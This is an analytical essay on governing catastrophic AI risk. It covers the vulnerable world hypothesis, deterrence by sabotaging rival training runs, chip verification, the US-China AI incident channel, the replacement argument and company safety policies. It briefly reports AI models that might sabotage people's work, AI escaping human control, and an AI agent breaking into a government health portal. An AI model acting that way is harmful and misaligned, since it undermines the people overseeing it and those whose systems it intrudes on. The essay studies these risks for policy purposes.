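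Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, humanity will at some point reach capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless it leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". He defines devastation as harm at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of the world's economic output for over a decade. In the default condition, governments cannot reliably prevent crimes that nearly everyone condemns, countries cannot reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so much that some would cause destruction even if they suffered greatly for it.

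Bostrom considers four ways to stabilise such a world:

- restrict the development of the technology
- change people's motives, so that hardly anybody wants to destroy
- prevent individuals and small groups from acting, by extremely effective policing
- create global governance strong enough to restrain states

Changing motives has to work almost perfectly, and so does policing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten million people could make a weapon that devastates civilisation, and that one in a million of them tries each year. That is ten attempts a year. Halving the number of people who want to try would leave five. If the police instead stopped 99% of the original ten, one attempt would still get through every ten years on average. To reduce this to one every thousand years, they would have to stop 99.99%.

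Bostrom imagines how a dangerous technology might be policed. Everyone would wear a device with cameras and microphones, and AI would alert officials to anything suspicious. He uses the example to show how extreme the remedy might have to be. He acknowledges that such a system could be abused, and he does not recommend building it now.

Many people object that mass surveillance, the proposed remedy, is itself a catastrophic risk. A government that watched everyone could stop terrorists, but it could also stop political opponents before they gained supporters. *Superintelligence Strategy* warns that surveillance run by AI might make a totalitarian regime unshakable. A permanent regime of this kind would be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's own earlier definition. The surveillance would create this danger even if no black ball exists, and nobody knows whether one does.

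The objection is convincing against building total surveillance as a precaution, but weaker against monitoring a few scarce materials, such as enriched uranium or synthetic DNA, which inspectors can do without watching everyone. Defences can also reduce how much policing a society needs. Neither approach helps if the weapon requires only common materials and no defence exists, and any answer to Bostrom's question of what a society should then give up will be hard to accept.

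### Deterrence between AI powers

States can be a danger too, especially if the first to use a technology can dominate all the others. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whose plan to deny AI to terrorists Toner criticises, think superintelligence could be such a technology. Their proposal for great powers in *Superintelligence Strategy* is a form of deterrence that they call mutual assured AI malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The reasoning is roughly this:

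1. A state that controlled superintelligence could threaten every other state's survival, and a state that lost control of it would endanger everyone.
2. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any state that tries to get far ahead.
3. They can do so fairly easily, by secretly degrading a training run, attacking a data centre's computers or, in the extreme case, bombing it.
4. A state that expects this will not make the attempt.

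Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say the leading AI powers are already in this position. To keep the situation stable, they want states to build data centres far from cities, let rivals see more of what happens inside them, and announce how they would escalate.

The weakest part of the case for deterrence by sabotage is the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A country with hidden submarines can retaliate after a nuclear attack, so it doesn't have to strike at the first warning. But sabotage must come before the rival finishes its superintelligence and copies it elsewhere. A government that thinks its rival is close to doing so has a reason to strike early, even on poor evidence.

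The evidence may well be poor, because a training run for a dominant military AI could look much like one for a commercial product. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10 of 1,000 large training runs are attempts at domination. Spies identify nine of them but raise false alarms about 5% of the other 990, or about 50 runs. Roughly 85% of the alarms would be false, and a state that attacked every flagged project would mostly hit harmless ones.

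Critics also doubt that the threat is credible. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, recalls that Henry Kissinger objected to nuclear brinkmanship on similar grounds in 1957, because a threat that risked Armageddon was hard to believe. Bombing a data centre in a country with nuclear weapons would be a smaller step, but it could still lead to nuclear war. Cyberattacks carry less risk of escalation, but they may only delay a project, and the victim can then move it to a hardened or secret site.

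The best reply is that rivals will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anybody recommends it. If so, they would be safer if they agreed in advance on what would provoke an attack and had a way to show that a project is harmless. These measures would be arms control in Schelling and Halperin's sense. Openness between rivals is more promising than threats because it could reduce false alarms even if no state ever carried out a threat.

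### What inspectors could check

Openness about AI would probably begin with hardware, because inspectors can count the specialised chips that a leading training run needs. *Superintelligence Strategy* suggests monitoring shipments, keeping inventories and adding a location-reporting feature to each chip. Governments would also have to verify that owners had retired their obsolete chips.

Counting the chips in a country could give a badly wrong figure for the computing power its companies use. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* gives estimates by the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. Before new US restrictions in November 2026, the institute expected nearly a third of China's advanced computing at the end of 2027 to come from rented data centres abroad, and another 7% from smuggled chips. If the total were equivalent to a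 million chips, an invented figure, 70,000 would be smuggled. By Barnett's estimate, that is enough for a leading training run, if somebody could bring the chips together in secret. Inspectors would need the cooperation of the countries that host the rented data centres, and some other way to find the smuggled chips.

Inspectors can know where a chip is without knowing what it is being used for. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers or simulate the weather. Inspectors could look for signs of a large training run in a data centre's records and power use, but they would also need proof that the records were complete. A limit on the number of chips is therefore easier to verify than a ban on a particular kind of research.

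The United States may begin tracking chips on its own. UA.News' *China to engage both parties in the US Congress* reports plans to add tracking of licensed chips to the annual defence bill. A chip that reports its location could help verify an agreement, but it could equally help the United States keep its lead, and China has little reason to cooperate with that. China's Commerce Ministry said the November restrictions violated understandings between the two presidents.

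### The US–China channel

This suspicion affected the first formal talks between the two governments about AI, in Switzerland in 2024. According to the Los Angeles Times article *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an academic worry and turned the discussion to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the newspaper that Chinese officials naturally see American proposals to limit a capability as "a trap". The two governments still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

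The Trump administration showed little interest in continuing until the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed American and Chinese officials. At a summit in Washington in September, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The American statement, described in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), uses Trump's preferred name for the technology, "super intelligence", while Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) calls it AI.

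The obvious model for the channel is the 1963 hotline, but an AI incident may be harder to explain than a movement of ships. This year an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government health data portal. If an American company's AI agents broke into a Chinese power grid by themselves, Beijing might take it for a deliberate attack. Washington could deny this only if it knew what had happened, and the company might not know yet. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, thinks each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other.

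Neither government's September account said what counts as an incident. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, in The Straits Times, quotes an investor who asked whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion or a market crash, and who would staff each end of the channel. These details could decide whether the channel works. If the threshold for an incident is too high, the first warning may come too late, and if it is too low, officials may stop paying attention. A government can also lie, and the channel would soon lose its value if it carried only denials.

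Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to involve humans in every major military operation that uses AI. If both armies kept to this, it would limit how they use AI, though not how powerful they make it. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting contains the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. The two governments also have to decide what counts as a major operation, and whether a human who approves a machine's recommendation in two seconds counts as involved.

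Earlier talks on military AI suggest that this will be slow. Trager recounts that when governments met at the United Nations in December 2021, after eight years of discussing autonomous weapons, they barely managed to agree on ten more days of talks. The American and Chinese armed forces are at least talking more often. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports a two-day meeting on crisis communication in early November and another on dangerous encounters at sea later that month. Progress on a memorandum on preventing accidents has been slow.

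The two civilian delegations, led by Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng, had already held a first round of the AI dialogue in September and scheduled another for 27 November, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a report from Taiwan by 聯合新聞網. Bessent wanted to use the talks to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. Sharing tests, like sharing warhead locks, would be useful even between competitors because each country is in danger from the other's accidents.

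Ferguson argued in June 2026 for a much bigger step, a rapid move to détente based on AI arms control, just as the superpowers turned to limits on nuclear weapons after the Cuban missile crisis. Those bitter rivals did reach agreements, but it took a crisis that nearly ended in nuclear war. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, told AFP that an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Trump opposes any "globalist regulation" of the technology, while China wants the United Nations to be the main forum, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026).

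The channel could make war less likely, as the hotline did, if it let one government convince the other that an AI attack was an accident. It would not prevent either country from building an AI system that nobody could control. To prevent that, the two countries would need limits on development that both could verify, and neither has offered any.

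## What one developer or country can do when others carry on

Until rivals agree on limits they can verify, a developer or country that wants to be careful has to decide what to do while others carry on. Many decide that holding back would be pointless, and they usually rely on the replacement argument:

1. If I stop, somebody else will do the same thing.
2. So my stopping will change nothing.
3. So I may continue.

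The philosopher Jonathan Glover discussed this argument in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons and defends himself by saying someone else would do it if he didn't. Glover replied that such people tend to overlook side effects. A refusal may influence colleagues, for instance, and someone who does one thing he believes is wrong may find it easier to do another.

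Glover also attacked the idea that an effect too small to notice does not count. He imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village of a hundred people, where each villager has a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. At first, each bandit steals one villager's lunch. Later, each bandit takes one bean from every bowl. Nobody notices the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. By the same reasoning, a company cannot excuse itself by showing that its part in an AI race is too small to measure.

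### When somebody else takes over

The replacement argument also assumes that a developer who leaves will certainly be replaced, and by one that is no better or worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that five developers each have an independent 2% risk of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one of them causes a catastrophe is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. The table shows how this changes if one of them leaves.

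| Who replaces the developer that leaves | Total risk |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.8% |
| An equally careful newcomer, with a 70% chance | 9.1% |
| An equally careful newcomer, for certain | 9.6% |
| A careless rival with a 5% risk, for certain | 12.4% |

The argument is correct only in the third row. In the second row, leaving lowers the total risk by about half a percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that reduction saves about 44 million lives in expectation.

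In the last row, leaving raises the total risk. This happens whenever the chance of replacement times the replacement's risk is greater than 2%, the risk the developer removes by leaving. For a rival with a 5% risk, the chance of replacement would have to be above 40%. Someone who says "a worse company would do it" therefore needs evidence of how likely replacement is and how much worse the other company would be.

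A New South Wales court considered the replacement argument in 2019, when a company proposing a coal mine at Rocky Hill said other mines would supply the coal if it did not. Chief Judge Brian Preston found this speculative. He added that an unacceptable harm does not become acceptable because a hypothetical other project might also cause it. Economics supports his first point. Without the mine, coal costs slightly more, so other mines produce more and some buyers use less. The extra production therefore replaces some of the missing coal, but rarely all of it.

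An AI developer that closed down would leave some work undone, though its engineers and chips might go straight to its rivals. Even if they did, defenders could repair a lot of software in the six months that MIRI thinks a Chinese company would need to catch up.

### Complicity

Some people reject the replacement argument even when replacement is certain, because they think it matters who does the harm. The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the standard example in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist with a family to support, can take a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who would pursue the research with more zeal. Williams faulted utilitarianism, which judges actions by their consequences, for making George's decision look easy. He thought George's projects and convictions should count in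 their own right.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat faced a similar choice. He left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up trying to build an atomic bomb. The project succeeded without him. His resignation had no effect on the bomb, but few people would say he should have stayed for that reason. Nobody could have counted on it in 1944, but he later helped to found the Pugwash conferences, where scientists from both sides of the Cold War discussed arms control, and shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize with them.

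Avoiding complicity is a good reason for an individual to leave when their departure would make little difference to the outcome. It is a weaker reason for a company whose departure would change the total risk a lot. If leaving raised the risk of extinction from 9.6% to 12.4%, the company would avoid complicity but add more than 200 million expected deaths. However, a company that stays for this reason has to be right that its replacement would be worse, and it has an obvious financial motive to believe so.

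### Marginal risk in company policies

AI companies have written a form of the replacement argument into their safety policies. They use marginal risk, the risk an action adds to what would exist without it. This is the right comparison in principle, but the company that wants to release a model is also the one estimating what its rivals will do.

In April 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its Preparedness Framework that allows it to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that it did not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm". It would also keep its safeguards "at a level more protective", presumably than the rival's. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause at the time. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that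 the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

Google DeepMind set a broader condition in its *Frontier Safety Framework* in February 2025, writing that its own adoption of the framework's procedures might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It recommended some of its measures to the whole industry, saying they would do society much less good if other developers did not adopt them.

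The argument that one developer's precautions achieve little while others carry on is strongest for theft. A terrorist who wants to steal a powerful model needs only one, so he will go to the company with the weakest security. If five companies have equally capable models and one of them greatly improves its security, he will steal from one of the other four. Similar reasoning applies to misuse, because a sixth model that helps attackers no more than the five they already have adds little.

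The argument that a developer adds little risk because others will carry on anyway is much weaker for AI that escapes human control. Every company that trains a dangerous system creates a separate chance of losing control of it, so the risks roughly add up. In the example, each of the five equally careful developers adds almost two percentage points to the total. A company therefore cannot show that its marginal risk is small just by showing that its system is no more likely to escape than its rivals'.

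### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause

Anthropic had gone further than its rivals by promising to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Its original Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023, as quoted by PC Gamer, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that case. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that keep the risks acceptable.

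This commitment was never quite unconditional. From October 2024, the policy let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a rival was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent protection, on the grounds that Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. This was an exception to a general rule that did not depend on competitors.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) changed the rule itself. It separates what the company plans to do whatever happens from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to following the recommendations alone. Its reason is a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do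 safety research and influence policy. According to Semafor, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Firstpost reports that the company also blamed the lack of effective regulation.

Anthropic acknowledges in the same document that the situation it describes "has not yet arisen". This admission is awkward because the company could have kept its pledge and used the exception if a careless rival did pull ahead. It can reply that keeping a promise it expected to break would have misled people, and that changing a policy early is more honest than changing it in the middle of a race.

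In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the research organisation GovAI described its initial reaction as "rather negative" but pointed out that Anthropic was not lowering any of its existing protections. Anthropic did change a demanding security standard for protecting models against theft from a plan of its own to a recommendation for the industry.

Other critics were harsher. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments. Some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything, and asked why anyone else should make such a promise if Anthropic could not keep one.

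This seems to be the most serious drawback of the change. In the middle range of Grace's game, a company will hold back only if it expects its rivals to. A pledge to pause regardless of what others do gives rivals a reason to expect restraint. If a company withdraws such a pledge under competitive pressure, its rivals will trust its next pledge less.

### How small increases add up

Anthropic defines marginal risk analysis as arguing that its systems' risks are relatively lower given the risks that other AI systems "unavoidably" pose. Calling those risks unavoidable is questionable, because the companies that own the other systems may be using the same argument.

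Suppose, with invented numbers, that the riskiest model in use carries a 1% chance of catastrophe. A company releases one that is 5% riskier, so the chance becomes 1.05%, and says correctly that it has added very little. A second company then compares its own model with the first company's and adds another 5%. After ten such releases the risk is

1% × 1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63%,

an increase of 63%. After twenty it is 2.65%. No company ever added more than a small amount, and every statement about marginal risk was true when the company made it. This is a ratchet, because each release becomes part of the baseline for the next and nothing brings the baseline back down.

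OpenAI's conditions would prevent the crudest form of this, in which two companies each relax their safeguards below the other's, because each must remain more protective than the other. But a company could still satisfy the condition about overall risk every time, since a 5% increase may not be "meaningful" in any single case. A fixed baseline would prevent this too. If every company compared its model with the original 1%, the first release would use up the whole 5% and the second would fail the condition.

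Anthropic's policy has a partial remedy. If the company thinks the risk from the whole industry is high and relies on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it has to publish an analysis of its competitors, the benefits of continuing, and what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. When the marginal-risk argument plays a major role, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that appoints some of the directors, must both approve the report. Anthropic also promises to acknowledge when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, even if the model adds little to the risk rivals already pose.

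These rules would make a ratchet visible but would not stop it, because the board can approve one small increase after another. Anthropic lists no changes to this clause up to July 2026.

### Promises that depend on what others do

Anthropic no longer promises to pause on its own, but it has made some promises that depend on what its competitors do. These promises apply mainly to "highly capable" models, which roughly means AI that could replace the company's researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress. The table includes the later wording from Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

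| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until there is a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To match or exceed their protection, and to delay until it can |
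| A competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at a similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | Nothing definite, though it "would strongly consider pausing" |

Anthropic promises least in the situation that worries people most, which is the last row. The promises in the earlier rows depend on evidence that may be hard to get. Anthropic admits that it often won't know whether a promise applies and will have to use its judgment. It is free to go ahead if it can't tell how careful its competitors are.

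A company could instead promise to hold back unless it has strong evidence that a named competitor has not done so. If it were unsure, it would hold back. This would make it more likely to be the only one to stop, but it could limit that risk by promising to stop for three months at first and then review what the others had done.

Anthropic revised its definition of "highly capable" in April and again in July 2026. Under the July version, a model that greatly speeds up research does not count as highly capable on that ground if other factors slow AI progress by as much. This is arguably reasonable, since Anthropic wants to identify the point where progress starts to accelerate out of control. But a promise is weaker when the company that made it can redefine its conditions.

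Conditional promises can defeat the replacement argument where stopping alone cannot. If each of five companies promises to limit its training once the other four make the same promise, the last to promise brings all five limits into force. The second premise is false for that company because its decision changes a great deal. Governments used this method in the Paris Agreement, which took effect only after at least 55 countries, producing at least 55% of the world's emissions, had ratified it. This meant that no country had to worry about being among the first few to be bound.

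For a conditional commitment to work among AI companies, they must all be able to observe whether the condition has been met. "If these four companies sign the same text and let the same inspectors in" is a much better condition than "if our competitors are safe", which is too vague.

### Evaluators inside the company

A careful company can supply some of that evidence about itself without waiting for anyone else. In 2025, Anthropic published a report arguing that there was a very low but not negligible risk that two of its models would sabotage people's work in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. It gave an unredacted draft to METR, an organisation that tests AI models, and METR published its own assessment, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). Such a review lets outsiders find mistakes in a company's argument, but it is less useful if the company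 wants to deceive them, because the reviewers depend on the company for much of the evidence.

Under Amodei's proposal of September 2026, companies would give a team of outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, the evaluators would check whether a company follows its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. An evaluator who sees the training process can notice problems that the company has corrected only on the surface, or that appear only in models it never sells.

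Financial Express' *‘We must slow the pace’* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same on the day Amodei published the proposal. One company's promise rarely leads so quickly to another's, but Altman also said that OpenAI had been discussing the pace of AI for weeks, so Amodei's essay may not have been the only cause. By November, Anthropic had begun working with its first embedded evaluators.

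Embedded evaluators would be most useful if they supplied the evidence that conditional promises depend on. Anthropic says it will match its competitors if there is strong evidence that they are safe, and evaluators inside those competitors could provide that evidence. They would need permission to tell other companies what they found, or at least whether a promise had been kept. Without that permission, they would help each company understand itself but do little to build trust between companies. They would also need the freedom to publish bad news, and an income that doesn't depend on the company they are judging.

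### The race to the top

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) defends staying in the race by arguing that a careful company can change how its rivals behave, which Amodei calls the race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to explain why to the companies they turned down. He says that after a few such messages, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He thinks customers and the press sometimes have a similar effect.

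If one of the five developers stays and its example lowers everyone's risk from 2% to 1.6%, the total risk falls to 7.7%, about the same as if it had left and nobody had replaced it. So if nobody would replace the company, staying is about as good as leaving when it cuts everyone's risk by a fifth. If somebody would certainly replace it, staying is better if it cuts everyone's risk at all.

Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that a company that leads the race to the top also makes others race towards superintelligence. He thinks that even the top would be far from safe enough. Amodei concedes part of this, writing that his strategy works better for the leading company but that being ahead also speeds up the field. Suppose that the company's presence makes its four rivals hurry, which raises the risk from each of them from 1.8% to 2%. If the company left and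 nobody replaced it, the total risk would be 7.0%. To do as well by staying, it would have to bring every company's risk, including its own, down to about 1.4%.

Nobody has measured either effect. Amodei's account of the recruits is plausible, but it supports his own strategy, and interest in a practice does not always lead to adoption. The evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices is better than the evidence about how much those practices lower the risk.

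Anthropic went further on 30 November 2026, when it paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed early training of its next model by six weeks, to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. It will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model in research on future ones. Amodei said the delay was a precaution, not a response to any particular danger.

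So Anthropic was willing to delay without a pledge that required it to, which counts against the critics who expected it never to let safety interfere with business. But the six-week delay was shorter than the lead that most leading companies are thought to have, so it doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were about to overtake it. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's share price rose on news of the delay, eleven days after it first sold shares to the public. One rise in a share price proves little, but it doesn't support the common assumption that investors will punish any restraint.

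### The White House accord

The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026 made a joint promise instead of six separate ones. They were Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, and President Trump signed it too. According to the text in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), each company will have:

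- controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and that keep them from hacking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator who checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems

Mascellino (2026) reports in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that the accord is voluntary, and Trump described it as "morally binding". It creates no government-appointed auditor or common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies will meet regularly to agree on standards.

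An accord without enforcement can still work if its signatories have their own reasons to keep it, as they do for most of this one. A company whose AI agents break into other people's computers faces lawsuits and lost customers, and hiring an auditor costs little compared with training a model. The accord also gives a board member or an employee a document to point to when the controls are inadequate.

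But the accord sets no level of danger at which a company must stop and no penalty for carrying on. An auditor who finds a serious flaw reports it to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires anyone to tell the public. Each company can choose its own auditor, so a strict one may lose business to a lenient one. No Chinese developer signed, so the replacement argument is as strong as before for anyone who mainly fears China.

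The accord would be a poor model for a promise that required the companies to give up more, such as a promise to slow down. Suppose each of the six would slow down only if it expected all the others to. A company that thought each of the other five was 90% likely to keep the promise, independently of the rest, would see only a 59% chance that all five would. If inspections raised its confidence in each to 98%, that chance would rise to 90%, so much of the value of verification is that it gives honest companies more reason to expect the others to comply.

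### Support for binding law

According to the accord, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops. Within one country, a law is the most direct answer to the replacement argument because it stops the company and its domestic replacements together. So a company that wants to be careful but fears losing its place has good reason to support one.

Amodei proposed five principles for such a law in November: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and limits on the general pace of progress. The risk assessments would also cover models that companies use only internally. Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027*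 (2026).

A company gives up little by supporting a law that hasn't passed, and strict rules can help a large company by keeping out smaller ones. Support for a rule that would constrain the company's own next model is better evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's waiting period is some evidence of this kind, since the company has started to follow a weak version of the speed limit it wants for everyone. But the wait is only fourteen days, and Amodei still thinks stopping AI development altogether is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build it first.

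Countries also use the replacement argument. The Dutch government argued in court that the Netherlands produces only a tiny share of the world's greenhouse gases, so a deeper cut would make no real difference to the climate. In 2019, in a case brought by the environmental group Urgenda, the Dutch Supreme Court rejected this defence and held that each country is responsible for its own part. It ordered the government to cut emissions by at least 25% from 1990 levels by the end of 2020.

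One country's law can also reach beyond its borders. The EU's duty to mitigate systemic risks applies to American and Chinese companies that put their most advanced models on the European market, and few of them will want to give up so many customers. The EU has much less influence over a model that a foreign company uses only for its own research. A company using AI to build more powerful AI would start with such internal models, so only the country where the developer works, or an agreement that includes that country, can do much about the danger from them.

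## How much reduction is enough

A law that binds every developer must still specify how much risk they may leave in place. Three claims are easy to confuse: that a measure has reduced the risk, that the risk is now as low as it reasonably can be, and that the remaining risk is acceptable.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's flaw-finding system carries a 2% annual risk of a blackout that kills thousands. The company adds a filter that cuts the risk to 1%. If it could also check its customers' identities at little cost and bring the risk down to 0.5%, then the risk is not yet as low as it could reasonably be. Even if the company does this and can afford no further measures, 0.5% may be too high for the people who depend on the grid.

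That last 0.5% is the residual risk, the risk that remains after every measure. The company could truthfully advertise a 75% reduction, but nobody could judge from that figure whether to accept the remaining risk. To show that the risk is as low as is reasonable, the company needs a list of the other available measures and their costs. It can show that 0.5% is acceptable only by comparing it with a standard for how much risk to accept.

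### The British tolerability framework

Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), has such a standard, with numbers. It grew out of a dispute over nuclear power. Sir Frank Layfield, who led the public inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, made a recommendation that led HSE to publish a comparison of nuclear and other risks in 1988. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, applies the same approach to hazards in general and sorts risks into three regions:

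- In the unacceptable region, an activity has to stop whatever its benefits, unless somebody can reduce the risk or there are exceptional reasons to keep it.
- In the tolerable region, people put up with a risk for the sake of its benefits. They expect those responsible to assess it properly, review it periodically and keep it as low as reasonably practicable, or ALARP.
- In the broadly acceptable region, the risk is insignificant. The regulator does not usually ask for more, though employers still have a legal duty to take reasonable precautions.

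The table gives HSE's guideline figures for the annual probability of death, or of an accident with many deaths.

| Who is at risk | Unacceptable above | Broadly acceptable below |
|---|---|---|
| A worker | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| A member of the public | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in a million |
| 50 or more people, in one accident at a major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 | – |

The limit is ten times stricter for the public than for workers because other people impose the risk on the public. HSE writes that these limits for individuals "rarely bite", since most industries do much better. In 1999–2000, for example, the annual risk for British construction workers was about 1 in 21,000.

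Regulators do not decide every case on the numbers alone. Gas killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Britain in the late 1990s, a risk in the broadly acceptable region, but HSE still took firm action because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks. After four young people died on a canoeing trip in Lyme Bay in 1993, the government began licensing adventure centres, even though such deaths had been rare.

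HSE based its limit for large accidents on a judgement about one place, Canvey Island on the Thames, where people live close to industrial plants. After Parliament discussed reports on the danger and the plants were improved, ministers judged the remaining risk to be just tolerable. The limit therefore reflects what one government was willing to accept, and HSE warns that it may not be suitable even for burst dams or crowded stadiums.

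### Gross disproportion

In the tolerable region, an employer must take a precaution unless the sacrifice it requires is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. The rule comes from the Court of Appeal's 1949 judgment in *Edwards v. National Coal Board*, a case about a miner who died when an unsupported roadway collapsed. The court held that a mine owner must weigh the risk against the sacrifice needed to avert it, "whether in money, time or trouble", as HSE quotes the judgment, and may omit the precaution only if the risk is insignificant compared with the sacrifice.

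HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* works through an example. An explosion at a chemical plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. It has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year, and the plant will run for 25 years. HSE valued the prevention of a death at £1,336,800 in 2003, so preventing the deaths is worth

20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 = £6,684.

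The injuries bring the total to £9,283. An ordinary cost–benefit analysis would therefore reject any precaution that cost more than about £9,300. HSE multiplies the benefit by a disproportion factor, which rises with the size of the danger and is unlikely to be more than 10 in this case. The company might have to spend up to about £93,000 to eliminate the risk. It would probably have to take a £50,000 precaution, even though that precaution would fail the ordinary test.

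This kind of calculation cannot justify a risk in the unacceptable region. A company also cannot use it to avoid established good practice, unless its alternative is clearly at least as effective.

### Where the figures fail for catastrophes

HSE's limit for individuals is too lenient for a danger that could kill everyone at once. If the annual risk of human extinction were 1 in 20,000, each person's risk would be half the limit for the public, and so tolerable. But that would mean 400,000 expected deaths a year and a 0.5% chance of extinction in a century.

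The UK Health and Safety Executive's (HSE) limit for large accidents could be extended by lowering the tolerable frequency in proportion to the number of deaths, though HSE doesn't propose this. An accident that killed 10 million people would then be tolerable only if its annual probability were below one in a billion. Nobody knows how to show that an advanced AI system is that safe.

The gross disproportion test needs a probability, and people disagree about the probability for AI. At HSE's 2003 value, eight billion lives are worth about £10.7 quadrillion. A precaution that lowers the annual risk of extinction by one in a million is therefore worth about £10.7 billion a year, before applying any disproportion factor. If it lowers the risk by one in a thousand, it is worth about £10.7 trillion a year. HSE warns in its checklist that some estimates for industrial accidents may be uncertain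 by a factor of three or more. Estimates of the risk from AI differ far more than that, so the result depends mostly on whose estimate the analyst uses.

The loss may also have no clear limit. If extinction counts as the loss of all future generations, the loss could be so large that it would justify almost any precaution at any price. If the loss is infinite, the test can't compare two precautions, because reducing the risk by 1% and reducing it by 50% both have infinite value. In 2009, the economist Martin Weitzman found a related problem in climate policy, where deep uncertainty about extreme warming can make the expected loss infinite. An analyst can avoid this by capping the loss, but then the choice of cap largely determines the answer.

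HSE describes tolerable risks as ones people accept to secure benefits. A worker at the chemical plant gets a wage for taking the risk and can look for another job. But a farmer who never uses AI gets almost none of the developer's profit and was never asked to accept the risk. If AI caused extinction, she would die along with the developer's shareholders, and nobody could compensate her.

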